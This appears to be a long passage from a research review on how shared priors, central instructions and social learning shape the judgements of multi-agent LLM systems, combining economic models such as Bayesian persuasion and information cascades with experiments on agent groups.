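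The harm is greater if only the group's average number matters. Morris and Shin point out that errors in the private signals tend to cancel out in an average, while the error in the public signal remains no matter how many agents there are. With ten agents and a public precision of 1, the ideal weight on the public signal would be 1/161, or 0.6%. If the agents kept that weight at 20%, their average would have an expected squared error of 0.044, about seven times the minimum.

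Many readers took the model as a warning to central banks against saying too much. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model supports openness. The maximum of (2r − 1)(1 − r) is one eighth, at r = 0.75. More public precision can therefore do harm only while the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as each private signal. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any single private agent.

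Svensson also compared having a public signal with having none. By this measure, the signal is harmful when its precision is below (2r − 1)β, which is 8 in the table. This threshold is always less than β, so a public signal at least as precise as each private one always leaves the group better off than having none.

In *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), a reply written with Hui Tong, Morris and Shin accepted both conclusions but noted that the second limit approaches β when agents care almost entirely about matching one another. At r = 0.95, a public signal must be 90% as precise as a private one to be better than no public signal. They wrote that whether a given signal is precise enough is an empirical question that depends on the context.

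They also dropped the assumption that the signals' errors are independent. Their new example has two agents, r is 0.5, and the private signals share part of their error, as they might if a flawed conventional wisdom had taken hold. The central bank has two sources, one of which contains the same shared error. It can publish its best estimate from both sources or from the independent one alone. If the two sources are equally precise, the combined estimate is twice as precise as the independent source, but it leads to an expected loss of 0.389, against 0.347 for the independent source. Svensson responded in a footnote that the shared error should weigh half as much in the bank's source, as it would if the bank collected and averaged the private signals. The combined estimate is then much better, with an expected loss of 0.2.

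Svensson's argument is weaker for AI agents than for central banks. A sentence in a system prompt may be one employee's impression from last year, while the agents read current inspection reports and logs. The sentence could easily be less than an eighth as precise as what they read. But a designer can choose r. Rewarding agents only for accuracy sets r to zero and removes the problem. Morris and Shin show that agents rewarded for differing from one another put too much weight on their private signals.

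Later work changed other parts of the model. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, studied a broader class of economies and also found that a motive to coordinate makes agents more sensitive to public information and the economy as a whole more volatile. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank act on the economy directly as well as make announcements, and concluded that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's case.

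The original model gives no social value to coordination, although agents that work together often need to match. Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, includes that value and still finds that public information does harm in some networks. It helps when all the agents have equally strong ties, but it can hurt when a small, tightly connected core has many followers. In one example, Bob and Carol want to match each other, and Ann wants to match Bob. Suppose Bob and Carol put a weight of 0.95 on matching and Ann puts a weight of 0.3 on it, and that private signals have a precision of 16 and the public signal has a precision of 1. By Murayama's formulas, Bob and Carol then give the public signal a weight of 56%. Ann must either follow Bob away from the truth or fail to match him, so the public signal raises her expected loss from 0.081 to 0.109. Bob and Carol gain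 more than she loses, but if six agents were in Ann's position, the group as a whole would be worse off. An orchestrator's many workers could be in that position if the orchestrator had to match another central agent.

### A centre with aims of its own

The argument so far assumes that the centre has no reason to mislead anyone, which is reasonable when one company runs every agent for its own benefit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this arrangement from shared environments, where several organisations deploy agents under common rules and their conflicting incentives can cause failures. For example, a marketplace that gives buyers' agents information about sellers may earn a commission on every sale, and so have a reason to mislead those agents.

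Such a centre can influence agents without lying. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

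Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with a less informative one. Out of 100 defendants, it would point to the 30 guilty ones and to 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that each of these 60 defendants is guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, and is therefore indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty.

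The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. Following the investigation is also right in 70, because the judge convicts all 30 guilty people but also 30 innocent ones.

Bayes' rule does limit the prosecutor, because the judge's posteriors must average to the prior. In 60% of cases the judge ends up at 50%, and in the other 40% at zero, which averages 30%. But the judge would have acquitted at 30% anyway, so falling to zero doesn't hurt the prosecutor. The prosecutor benefits from this sharp cut-off between acquitting and convicting. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* gives an example without a cut-off, in which a politician wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. The bureaucrat's effort rises with the policy's expected value, but by less and less. Good news then adds less effort than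 equally likely bad news of the same size takes away, so if the politician and bureaucrat share a prior, no experiment helps the politician. A buyer's agent that adjusts the size of its order gradually may be harder to exploit than one that accepts or rejects a seller outright.

The prosecutor must also report honestly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption by letting a political leader sometimes replace a central bank's report with her own message. The firm that reads the message can't tell whether she replaced the report, so it has to allow for that possibility when it decides how much to invest.

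The prosecutor must also know the judge's prior to design the investigation. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants and must infer what the judge believes from that rate.

A centre that wrote the agents' prior already knows what it is, and can also choose a false one, which the prosecutor in the original example cannot do. Suppose the prosecutor could make the judge believe that 40% of defendants are guilty when the true figure is 30%. The judge would then convict on weaker evidence, so the prosecutor could design an investigation that implicates two thirds of the innocent defendants along with all the guilty ones, and still persuade the judge. The conviction rate would rise to 77%, and only 39% of the people convicted would be guilty, although the judge would believe that 50% were. If the prosecutor could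 set the prior above 50%, the judge would convict everyone without an investigation.

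## Evidence: do shared priors shift the judgements of AI groups?

The calculations so far assume that agents follow Bayes' rule, but LLM agents follow it only loosely. Experiments show that shared beliefs often shift a group's conclusions. There is much less evidence on whether these beliefs make groups less accurate, because many of the experiments used questions with no correct answer.

### Beliefs from training

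Agents that run on the same model share any beliefs it learned in training. To measure how strongly such a belief affects a conversation, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the other agent's arguments. To do this, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements, on subjects ranging from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent began with a short monologue that argued for an assigned opinion, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The two then exchanged arguments for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both agents for their opinions and kept the question out of the agents' memory. They ran 25 discussions for each statement and pair of starting opinions, on each of six models.

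They then fitted a formula for how far an agent's opinion moves in one round. Its two main terms are:

a × (other agent's opinion − own opinion) + b × (topic attractor − own opinion)

The first term is the effect of interaction. The second is *topic bias*, a pull towards a fixed point called the topic attractor, which the researchers estimated from the discussions. Two smaller terms are agreement bias, a tendency to agree with any statement, and anchoring bias, which pulls the second speaker towards the first speaker's opening position. To distinguish topic bias from agreement bias, the researchers also asked about the opposite of each statement. An agent with a settled view of climate change should reverse its answer, while an agent that tends to agree with anything will agree with both statements.

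The formula shows why a trained belief can decide what two agents agree on. Interaction moves the agents by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it leaves their average unchanged, but the pull toward the attractor shifts it. If one agent starts at +2 and the other at −2, with the attractor at +1 and b at 0.5, their average rises from 0 to +0.5 after one round, however strongly they influence each other.

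Brockers and colleagues found that, in all six models, topic bias explained more of the movement in opinions than any other term. The attractor was usually close to the opinion the model gave when nobody had assigned it one. On climate change, vaccination and the shape of the earth, it lay towards the scientific consensus. Opinions settled after one or two rounds. Agreement bias was about as strong as topic bias in Llama-3.1-8B but close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Anchoring bias predicted very little in any model.

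GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the two most capable models, also differed from the other four in that the estimated effect of interaction tended to be larger than that of topic bias. More capable agents may therefore depend less on biases acquired in training. However, these two models also changed their opinions least, so the effect of interaction was large mainly relative to their small biases. They also differ from the other four in developer and training, and Brockers and colleagues do not claim that capability explains the result.

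To test whether a model's own opinion influences the attractor, the researchers changed the opinion by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They sorted Telegram messages about climate change into five levels of agreement and trained a separate version of Mixtral on 725 messages from each level. The attractor shifted with the level of agreement in the training messages. It fell below zero for agents both trained and told to strongly disagree that climate change is important. In the other models compared, it stayed positive even for agents told to strongly disagree. This is the best evidence that a trained belief helps determine where a discussion ends, although it comes from one model and one topic.

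The same thing happens in larger groups. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues ran 764 experiments with networks of 20 agents, mostly for 80 rounds. The agents used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and discussed eight subjects, including bitcoin, veganism and remote work, with each agent starting for, against or neutral. The researchers compared the results with the DeGroot model, a standard account of how people in a network reach agreement. In that model, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions, so the group should end at a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which well-connected agents count for more.

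The agents usually reached agreement, but often not on the position the DeGroot model predicted. The model correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, against or neutral 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In a further 150 experiments, the researchers started groups with large majorities on one side. Groups that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could turn against it. Groups discussing veganism leaned the other way, towards favouring it.

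Disagreement shrank at close to the rate that the DeGroot model predicts. In that model, disagreement halves every ln 2/(−ln |λ|) rounds, where λ is calculated from the network and the weights. The size of λ is between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 when agents have few connections or rely mostly on themselves. Disagreement halves every round when |λ| is 0.5, and about every 6.6 rounds when it is 0.9. So the network determined how quickly the agents agreed, but what they agreed on depended mostly on the subject and the AI model.

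*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that compete to persuade others. The outcomes depended more on the model's prior leaning on the topic than on which agent did the persuading or which spoke first.

These experiments show that a trained belief can overcome an assigned position, but they don't measure how it competes with real private evidence. Researchers assigned the opinions at random, so an agent that drops one discards no evidence about what is true. An agent in the brake-parts case does discard evidence if it ignores its inspection report. If a model returns to the view that the earth is round, its training has improved the group's answer.

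### An anchor that the agents never state

Pokharel and Dantu (2026) studied medical diagnosis, which has correct answers, in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. They gave three agents the same list of symptoms and asked for the five most likely diseases, with probabilities. The agents were arranged in a ring, and in each of five further rounds, each agent saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. The researchers ran ten cases three times on each of three models, for a total of 90 runs.

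If agents only average their opinions, no probability can rise above the highest one that any agent started with. But in one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's starting figure. The probability of the correct disease exceeded the starting range by more than ten percentage points in 77% of runs with this model, and in about a quarter of runs with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

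Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, an internal belief that keeps influencing the agent even though it never appears in the agent's first answer. In their formula, each agent moves partly towards its neighbour and partly towards its anchor. This formula has more adjustable numbers than simple averaging, so it was bound to fit better on the runs used to set those numbers. A fairer test was to fit it to two runs of a case and predict the third.

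| Model | Variation explained by averaging | Variation explained with a hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13% | worse than no prediction |

The figures are shares of the variation in round-to-round changes. "Worse than no prediction" means that assuming the same average change every time would have been more accurate. Only Llama clearly passed the test, and Pokharel and Dantu describe the hidden anchor as close to a single-model phenomenon.

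Double counting, described in the previous section, could also explain Llama's behaviour, and it doesn't require a hidden belief. Under Bayes' rule, two agents should become more confident in COVID when they exchange independent evidence that favours it. These agents had no independent evidence, since they shared a model and a list of symptoms, but their confidence would still rise if each treated its neighbour's answer as independent. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchor from the agents' answers and did not look for it inside the model.

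The movement didn't lead to good diagnoses. Llama's groups ended on the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

### Beliefs in the instructions

Instructions are easier to study than training because researchers can remove them. In experiments from *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, every agent's system prompt contained positive, negative or neutral statements about how the agents regard one another (attitude), how much they believe one another (trust), or how they respond to one another's proposals (influence).

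The instructions in these experiments set expectations about colleagues. An instruction to trust colleagues makes an agent give their answers more weight as evidence. Unlike the instruction "this supplier is reliable", it doesn't make any particular answer more likely at the start. The experiments therefore show how a shared instruction can affect a group, but they don't test a central prior.

In one set of experiments, teams of three agents answered multiple-choice questions with known answers. The agents answered alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing the others' responses. Some teams were given statements describing all their relationships as positive, and others were given no statements about relationships. The two were compared across two teams, two sets of questions and three kinds of relationship. Teams with entirely positive relationships were less accurate in 10 of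 the 12 comparisons, equally accurate in one and more accurate in one.

One condition shows how agreement and accuracy can come apart. It used a team of three open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, and statements about influence. Among the questions on which the agents first disagreed, the results were:

| Outcome after discussion | All relationships negative | All relationships positive |
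|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the right answer | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Agreed on a wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Did not all agree | 66.2% | 23.1% |

The positive instruction doubled the share of right agreements and nearly tripled the share of wrong ones. Unanimous answers were therefore less reliable under the positive instruction (58% right) than under the negative one (67%). The two columns don't cover exactly the same questions, since the instructions also affected the agents' first answers.

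The open-weight team's final answers were more accurate with positive relationships than with negative ones in every comparison, so friendly agents are not simply worse. The agents usually did better still with no relationships added. Even a statement that all relationships were neutral lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, so some of the harm may come from adding any text about relationships.

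Agreement is sometimes the goal. In another set of experiments, agents acted as fishermen who shared a stock of fish and had to limit their catch so that the stock could recover. Groups with more positive relationships generally fished more sustainably than groups with negative ones. In 10 of 12 comparisons among groups of three, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement was entirely above zero. This fits the theoretical case for common priors, in which a shared expectation helps agents coordinate even if it doesn't help them find the truth.

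Yazici and colleagues found a comparable effect when they told agents exactly how much weight to give their own opinions. Groups given these instructions ended with less disagreement, even though the instructions contained nothing about bitcoin or veganism. The average spread of final opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.083 with the instructions and 0.165 without them.

Huang and colleagues studied something closer to a central prior about the world. They built a trading system in which one agent analyses the market, a second proposes a decision and a third carries it out. All three saw the user's first instruction. In two of the four groups of runs, the user told the agents never to sell. In the other two, the user wanted to hold the shares until the price jumped, mistakenly believing that another company was about to buy the firm. Later messages brought news and prices that contradicted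 the instruction. The agents' main goal was to protect or increase the user's money, and following the instruction came second.

The system changed course early in only one of the 12 runs. In four of the six runs with the order never to sell, it sold nothing. It sometimes abandoned the mistaken belief about a takeover, but only when the evidence was overwhelming, such as a halt in trading, and typically after heavy losses. The instruction also seems to have affected how the agents read the news, since the analyst sometimes treated pessimistic reports as neutral, which weakens the evidence before other agents can consider it.

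These runs show how persistent a shared instruction can be, but not how much it changed the agents' behaviour. Huang and colleagues report no runs without the instruction, so some of the agents might have held the shares anyway. "Never sell" is also an order rather than a belief, so an agent can obey it while expecting the price to fall.

### Separately built models with similar errors

A company could try to avoid a shared belief by using models from different developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested how different such models are. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known, taken from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. He defined a model's error as the probability it gave to "yes" minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no").

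The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some models had probably seen some of the answers in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions most suspected of this and got 0.78. By the formula for the effective number of agents, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro's own estimate is 1.3.

However, errors measured this way can be correlated even if nobody has a false belief. Suppose two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. On every toss they are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so the correlation between their errors is 1, although both gave the best possible forecast. Real events are also partly unpredictable, which raises the correlation between any two forecasters' errors.

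The human forecasts on Metaculus give a rough idea of how much of the correlation comes from unforeseeable outcomes. Their average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the models, which ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. If everything the crowd got wrong was unforeseeable, those outcomes would produce a correlation of around 0.5 between the models' errors. The rest of the 0.77 suggests either that the models share mistakes or that they all lacked something the crowd knew. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which also suggests shared mistakes.

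Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. Such spread is one step in the feedback loop that worries Acemoglu and colleagues, in which people repeat an AI system's answers and the next system learns from them. He used 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023.

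The crowd moved towards what the models would have forecast, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' forecasts also tended to point towards the truth, and so did the news people were reading. Once Spiro allowed for the actual outcomes, the models had no statistically significant effect. The crowd closed an estimated extra 2.3% of the gap between its earlier forecast and the models' forecast (95% confidence interval: −2.7% to 7.3%).

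This null result rules out a large average effect on these forecasters over that period, because the interval excludes a movement of even a tenth of the gap, but a smaller effect remains possible. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and he calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. The second forecast came only about two months after the launch. GPT-4o did not exist in early 2023, so its forecasts are only a proxy for what people might have heard from ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasters are skilled and care about their records, so other people might defer to a model more readily.

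In a third test, Spiro compared where people and models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, people overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25.0 percentage points and the models by 24.9. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, though it should have risen if people had been absorbing the models' errors. The change was not statistically significant, and five subject areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but the earlier similarity makes sense if the models learned the errors from human writing. Using a second developer's model won't remove an error that both models learned from the same public record.

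### When a majority overrules a prior

Huang and colleagues also ran experiments in which a prior did not determine the outcome. Ten agents debated how to fix a new smartphone that overheated and drained its battery. Analysts who had read customer reviews favoured slowing the processor. Software engineers who had read the diagnostic logs favoured a software patch, which was the right fix. A moderator heard the debate and made the decision. The researchers told the moderator at the start which option to favour, but did not tell it to follow the majority.

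Four versions of the debate were each run four times. In one version, the moderator began with the wrong preference and seven of the ten agents were engineers, who moved the moderator to the right answer in three of the four runs. In another, the moderator began with the right preference and seven of the ten agents were analysts, who moved the moderator away from the right answer in all four runs.

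This is evidence against the idea that a prior held at the centre of a system always wins. But only the moderator held this prior, whereas a central prior would have belonged to the majority as well. The seven analysts had also read the same kind of evidence, reviews in which about 80% of customers mentioned heat or the battery, so their views were closer to one opinion repeated seven times than to seven independent ones. On this reading, the experiment shows that a belief most agents share can prevail even when the deciding agent starts out against it.

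Each version was run only four times, so a moderator that chose by coin toss would follow the majority in all four runs of a given version one time in 16.

A related experiment had no moderator with an opposing prior. Ten agents reported on a false story: seven quickly retrieved popular news stories, and three checked specialist sources. A summarising agent then decided whether the story was true, and was wrong in six of ten runs. The popular sources also looked authoritative and had more views and likes, so we can't tell how much of this result was due to the number of agents alone.

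Huang and colleagues' experiment on authority more cleanly isolates the effect of a single sentence. Five agents worked in sequence on a patient's treatment. The second recommended the correct plan, based on medical guidelines. The third, playing a senior doctor, recommended a wrong plan because the researchers had told it to reason badly. The fourth checked the plan for dangers such as allergies, and the fifth wrote the final version. In half of the runs, the last two agents also read that the senior doctor was highly experienced, along with a warning that authorities can be wrong.

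The final plan followed the senior doctor in all ten runs that included that description and in none of the ten that didn't. The medical evidence and the bad recommendation were the same in both conditions. The researchers call this a deterministic failure, but ten runs can't establish that. A system that fails 75% of the time would still fail every run in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs. The runs also all used one patient's clinical information, and another patient might produce a different result.

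In the majority experiments, the moderator often gave up its starting opinion after a debate. In the authority experiment, the belief that the senior doctor was experienced outweighed correct evidence, and both agents that should have caught the mistake had received that belief from the same source. However, this was a belief about a colleague, like those in the relational experiments. Neither the majority experiments nor the authority experiment measured how agents weigh a stated probability against evidence of known quality.

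### The missing experiment

The most direct test would give every agent the same numerical prior, vary the prior's accuracy, and measure how often the group is right. A brief search found no such study, though one may exist.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) has the closest design. In one task, three agents judge the state of a machine. Each sees a private sensor reading that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same inspection result. The researchers generate the cases from known probabilities, so they can calculate the exact Bayesian answer. They then combine the agents' probabilities by averaging them, by adding their log odds, or by using a corrected rule that counts the shared evidence only once. The task is very close to the shipment example in the previous section, but the agents share evidence rather than a stated prior. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) does put numbers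 into the prompt, by telling a model how many earlier respondents said yes, but those earlier answers are right only half the time by design, and the model answers alone.

A test could use the shipment example almost unchanged. Researchers would tell all 11 agents that 50%, 60%, 69%, 71%, 80% or 90% of shipments are sound. If the agents followed Bayes' rule, their vote would become sharply less accurate once the stated figure passed 70%. The drop would probably be less abrupt with LLM agents, because they may differ in how much weight they give the figure. They might ignore it, or follow it even when it is weaker evidence than their tests.

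Without such results, nobody can say how wrong a central prior must be before agents would do better without one. The existing experiments also don't establish whether LLM groups give a stated prior too much weight. A group that reaches a wrong answer may have weighed a false prior exactly as Bayes' rule requires, in which case the prior needs improving, or it may have neglected its evidence, in which case the agents do. Experimenters can tell these apart only if they know the strength of both the prior and the evidence.

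The benefits are equally uncertain. None of these experiments compared a group given an accurate base rate with a group given none, so the large gain in the fraud example is still only a calculation. To measure both effects, researchers would have to vary the true share of sound shipments as well as the share they tell the agents. They would also need to record each agent's probability estimate before any discussion, to tell whether the prior had already hidden the evidence in the individual answers or the agents lost it later by listening to one another.

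## What happens to a central error when agents learn from one another

Agents that start from the same false belief might correct it by watching one another, because each may have seen something the others haven't. They might also copy one another and make the error permanent. The outcome depends largely on whether they can see each other's evidence or only each other's choices.

### Copying earlier choices

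Suppose the manufacturer's agents judge a shipment of brake parts one after another instead of voting all at once. Each agent runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier agents' verdicts but not their test results. The agents know that half of all shipments are sound. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced chooses its verdict by tossing a coin.

The first agent follows its test. Suppose its verdict is "sound". If the second agent's test is clean, it agrees. If its test finds a fault, the two tests cancel out and the agent chooses either verdict with equal probability. Suppose it also reaches "sound", and then the third agent's test finds a fault.

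The third agent gives the first verdict a likelihood ratio of 7/3, the full strength of a test. The second verdict is weaker evidence, because it may have come from the coin. The second agent would say "sound" 85% of the time if the shipment were sound (70% from clean tests, plus half of the other 30%) and 65% of the time if it were defective. The third agent therefore calculates:

7/3 × 85/65 × 3/7 = 17/13, or 57%

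The third agent says "sound" even though its own test indicated otherwise. It would have said the same after a clean test, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its verdict. The fourth agent is then in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. This is an *information cascade*, in which each agent copies earlier choices regardless of its own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of it in 1992, and so did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

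If the first two verdicts differ, the second agent must have followed its test. The two verdicts cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh. We can therefore take the agents in pairs. A pair agrees on the right verdict with a probability of 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%, and on the wrong one with a probability of 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. The share of cascades that are wrong is:

19.5/(19.5 + 59.5) = 0.247

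About 25% of cascades are wrong, and a cascade has almost certainly begun by the tenth agent. A thousand agents deciding in sequence do little better than the first agent alone, which is right 70% of the time. They do worse than three agents that vote simultaneously, each relying on its own test, because the majority of those three is right 78% of the time. Pooling 101 of the tests would give the wrong answer for fewer than one in 10,000 shipments.

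An agent that reasons correctly knows that nearly all the verdicts in a cascade carry no information, so the thousandth agent still puts the chance that the verdict is right at 75%. This makes a cascade easy to break. An agent with a test that is right 80% of the time would act on its own result, and its verdict would give later agents new information. An outsider who sees a thousand matching verdicts may be much harder to persuade.

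The 25% figure assumes that an agent flips a coin when its evidence is evenly balanced. In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), the agent follows its own test result instead. The second verdict then always reveals the second agent's test result, and only about 16% of cascades are wrong.

### A false prior in a sequence

Now suppose the manufacturer tells the agents that 60% of shipments are sound, when the true figure is still 50%. This would do no harm in a simultaneous vote, because the prior is below the accuracy of the tests. When the agents decide in sequence, however, it makes cascades towards "sound" start more easily. One "sound" verdict raises the odds that the shipment is sound to 3/2 × 7/3 = 7/2, a probability of 78%. If the second agent's test indicates "defective", its estimate falls only to 60%, so it still copies the first agent. A cascade towards "defective"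 needs two more "defective" verdicts than "sound" ones.

As a result, the agents pass 38% of defective shipments and reject 11% of sound ones. With the correct prior, both figures would be 25%. The total number of errors is the same, but far more of them let faulty brake parts into cars.

A stated prior of 51% would have the same effect as 60% or 69%, because anywhere in that range the prior only breaks ties. When agents watch one another, a tiny error in a central prior can therefore cause a large change in what they do.

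If the prior is above 70%, the cascade starts with the first agent, and the verdicts provide no evidence, just as in a simultaneous vote.

### Controlling the evidence

Whoever supplies the agents' evidence can start or prevent a cascade without changing the prior. Arghal and colleagues study a planner who chooses the precision of each agent's signal, meaning the probability that the signal is right. The planner knows no more than the agents do, cannot lie or leave out bad news, and must show them the precision it chose. Changing the precision from its normal level costs money.

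A planner that wants the agents to choose correctly buys them a perfect signal, if it can afford one, when earlier choices leave the probability close to 50%. When earlier choices point strongly one way, it spends nothing. In between, it buys the least precise signal that an agent would still act on. For example, if earlier choices suggest a 75% chance that a product is good, it buys a signal that is right 75% of the time. A planner that cared only about the current agent would stop spending sooner, because it would ignore what later agents learn from an informative choice.

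Another kind of planner wants every agent to buy the product, good or bad, and will sometimes pay to make the evidence worse. Suppose signals are normally right 70% of the time and the agents think there is a 65% chance that the product is good. An agent with a bad signal would refuse to buy. But if the planner makes signals right just under 65% of the time, an agent will buy whatever its signal. Its purchase then reveals nothing to the others, so their belief stays at 65%, and the planner can do the same with the next agent. By the same logic, a company that had given its agents a false prior of 65% could keep them from correcting it by giving them poor tests, without making another false statement.

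When the agents are already set on refusing, the biased planner may instead pay for a more precise signal. The signal will probably bring bad news, but that can't hurt the planner, since the agents would refuse anyway.

Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which LLMs played the planner, the buyers of a new car, and the writer of the messages the buyers received. When the car was bad, biased planners lowered the buyers' welfare by 40% to 50% compared with leaving the signals alone. For most levels of belief, the LLM planner chose a precision within 10% of the mathematical optimum.

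A controller can also use its position to slow herding. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, build agents in which an LLM reads a text and a separate Bayesian program updates the belief and chooses the action. They prove that a sequence of these agents always ends in a cascade, even if the agents share a limited number of private observations. Their controller delays the cascade by weighing better estimates against the privacy that agents lose when they reveal what they saw. The proof relies on the Bayesian program, so it doesn't establish that an LLM deciding by itself would herd.

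### Sharing every result

A cascade forms because agents see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. Sharing that evidence is the obvious remedy, but *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) shows that it can create a different problem. In the paper's hiring game, ten managers repeatedly hire from ten groups of candidates and learn after each hire whether it succeeded. Some managers learn only from their own hires, while others also see every choice and result of the other nine.

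The managers were simulated Bayesian learners, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, or some of the 2,000 people who took part. Sharing helped all three kinds of manager find the best group of candidates when one was better than the rest, but it made managers favour a few groups for no reason when all were equally good.

| Managers | Rounds | Gain from sharing when one group is best | Hires with sharing when all groups are equal |
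|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learners | 1,000 | 2.1% | More than half go to a few groups |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.75% | About 80% go to one group |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | One group gets most final-round hires in over 78% of trials |

GPT-4o agents that learned alone gave each group between 5% and 15% of their hires. The rows are hard to compare because the games differed in length and the GPT-4o agents received summaries of the results instead of the raw numbers.

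Sharing results concentrates hiring on one group because managers learn only about the groups they hire from. Suppose two equally good groups have early records of three successes in four and one in four. If all ten managers see these records, they all hire from the first group, and nobody collects the evidence that would show the second is just as good. If each manager sees only its own results, different groups look better to different managers by chance, so their hires stay spread across both groups.

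Whether this is a distortion depends on whether the benchmark is the outcome for employers or for candidates. The Bayesian learners made as many successful hires with sharing as without it, so the employers lost nothing. But candidates in the neglected groups were worse off, even though they were just as good as the others.

Gao and Bai found that a deliberately optimistic prior reduced the problem by making managers explore more. Having more groups to choose from also increased exploration, but neither removed the bias. If managers expect every group to do very well, the groups they hire from will disappoint them, and the untried groups will look better by comparison. An inaccurate central prior can therefore help by making agents collect evidence they would otherwise never see.

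### An aggregator that learns from its users

Agents that never watch one another may still learn from one another through a service they all consult. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a service to the DeGroot model of repeated averaging. Each agent starts with one private signal, and no new evidence arrives. The benchmark is the plain average of all the signals.

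The aggregator's output a and agent i's belief pᵢ change by these rules:

a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t)

In the first rule, m(t) is the average of the agents' beliefs, weighted by each agent's share of the aggregator's training data. The aggregator's persistence is ρ, so it updates quickly when ρ is low. In the second rule, Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and βᵢ is how much agent i relies on the aggregator. At the start, the agents average their signals with one another, and the aggregator's first output is the weighted average of the same signals.

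Suppose two agents with signals of 0 and 10 give each other equal weight. Without an aggregator, both move to 5, which is the benchmark. If we add an aggregator trained only on the first agent and set reliance and persistence to 0.5, its first output is 0, while the agents are both at 5. In the next step, each agent moves halfway towards 0 and the aggregator moves halfway towards 5. They all arrive at 2.5 and stay there, so the second agent's signal gets a quarter of the weight instead of the half it has in the benchmark.

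The same rules show what happens to a central prior built into the aggregator. Suppose both agents have a signal of 10, but the developer has set the aggregator's first output to 0. The agents and the aggregator then settle at 5, although nobody has seen any evidence for a figure below 10. When the agents already agree with one another, the aggregator's starting value keeps this share of the final belief:

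β/(1 − ρ + β)

Here it is one half, and if persistence were 0.9, it would be 83%. Averaging reduces an initial error but never removes it. Only new evidence could do that, and the model doesn't include any.

An aggregator can also repair a group's judgement. Suppose the agents with signals of 0 and 10 both give the first agent three quarters of the weight. Without an aggregator, they settle at 2.5, below the benchmark of 5. An aggregator trained only on the second agent brings them to 5 if reliance is 0.25 and persistence is 0.5. If reliance is 0.5 instead, they overshoot to 6.25. To choose the training weights, the designer would have to know who listens to whom and how much the agents trust the aggregator.

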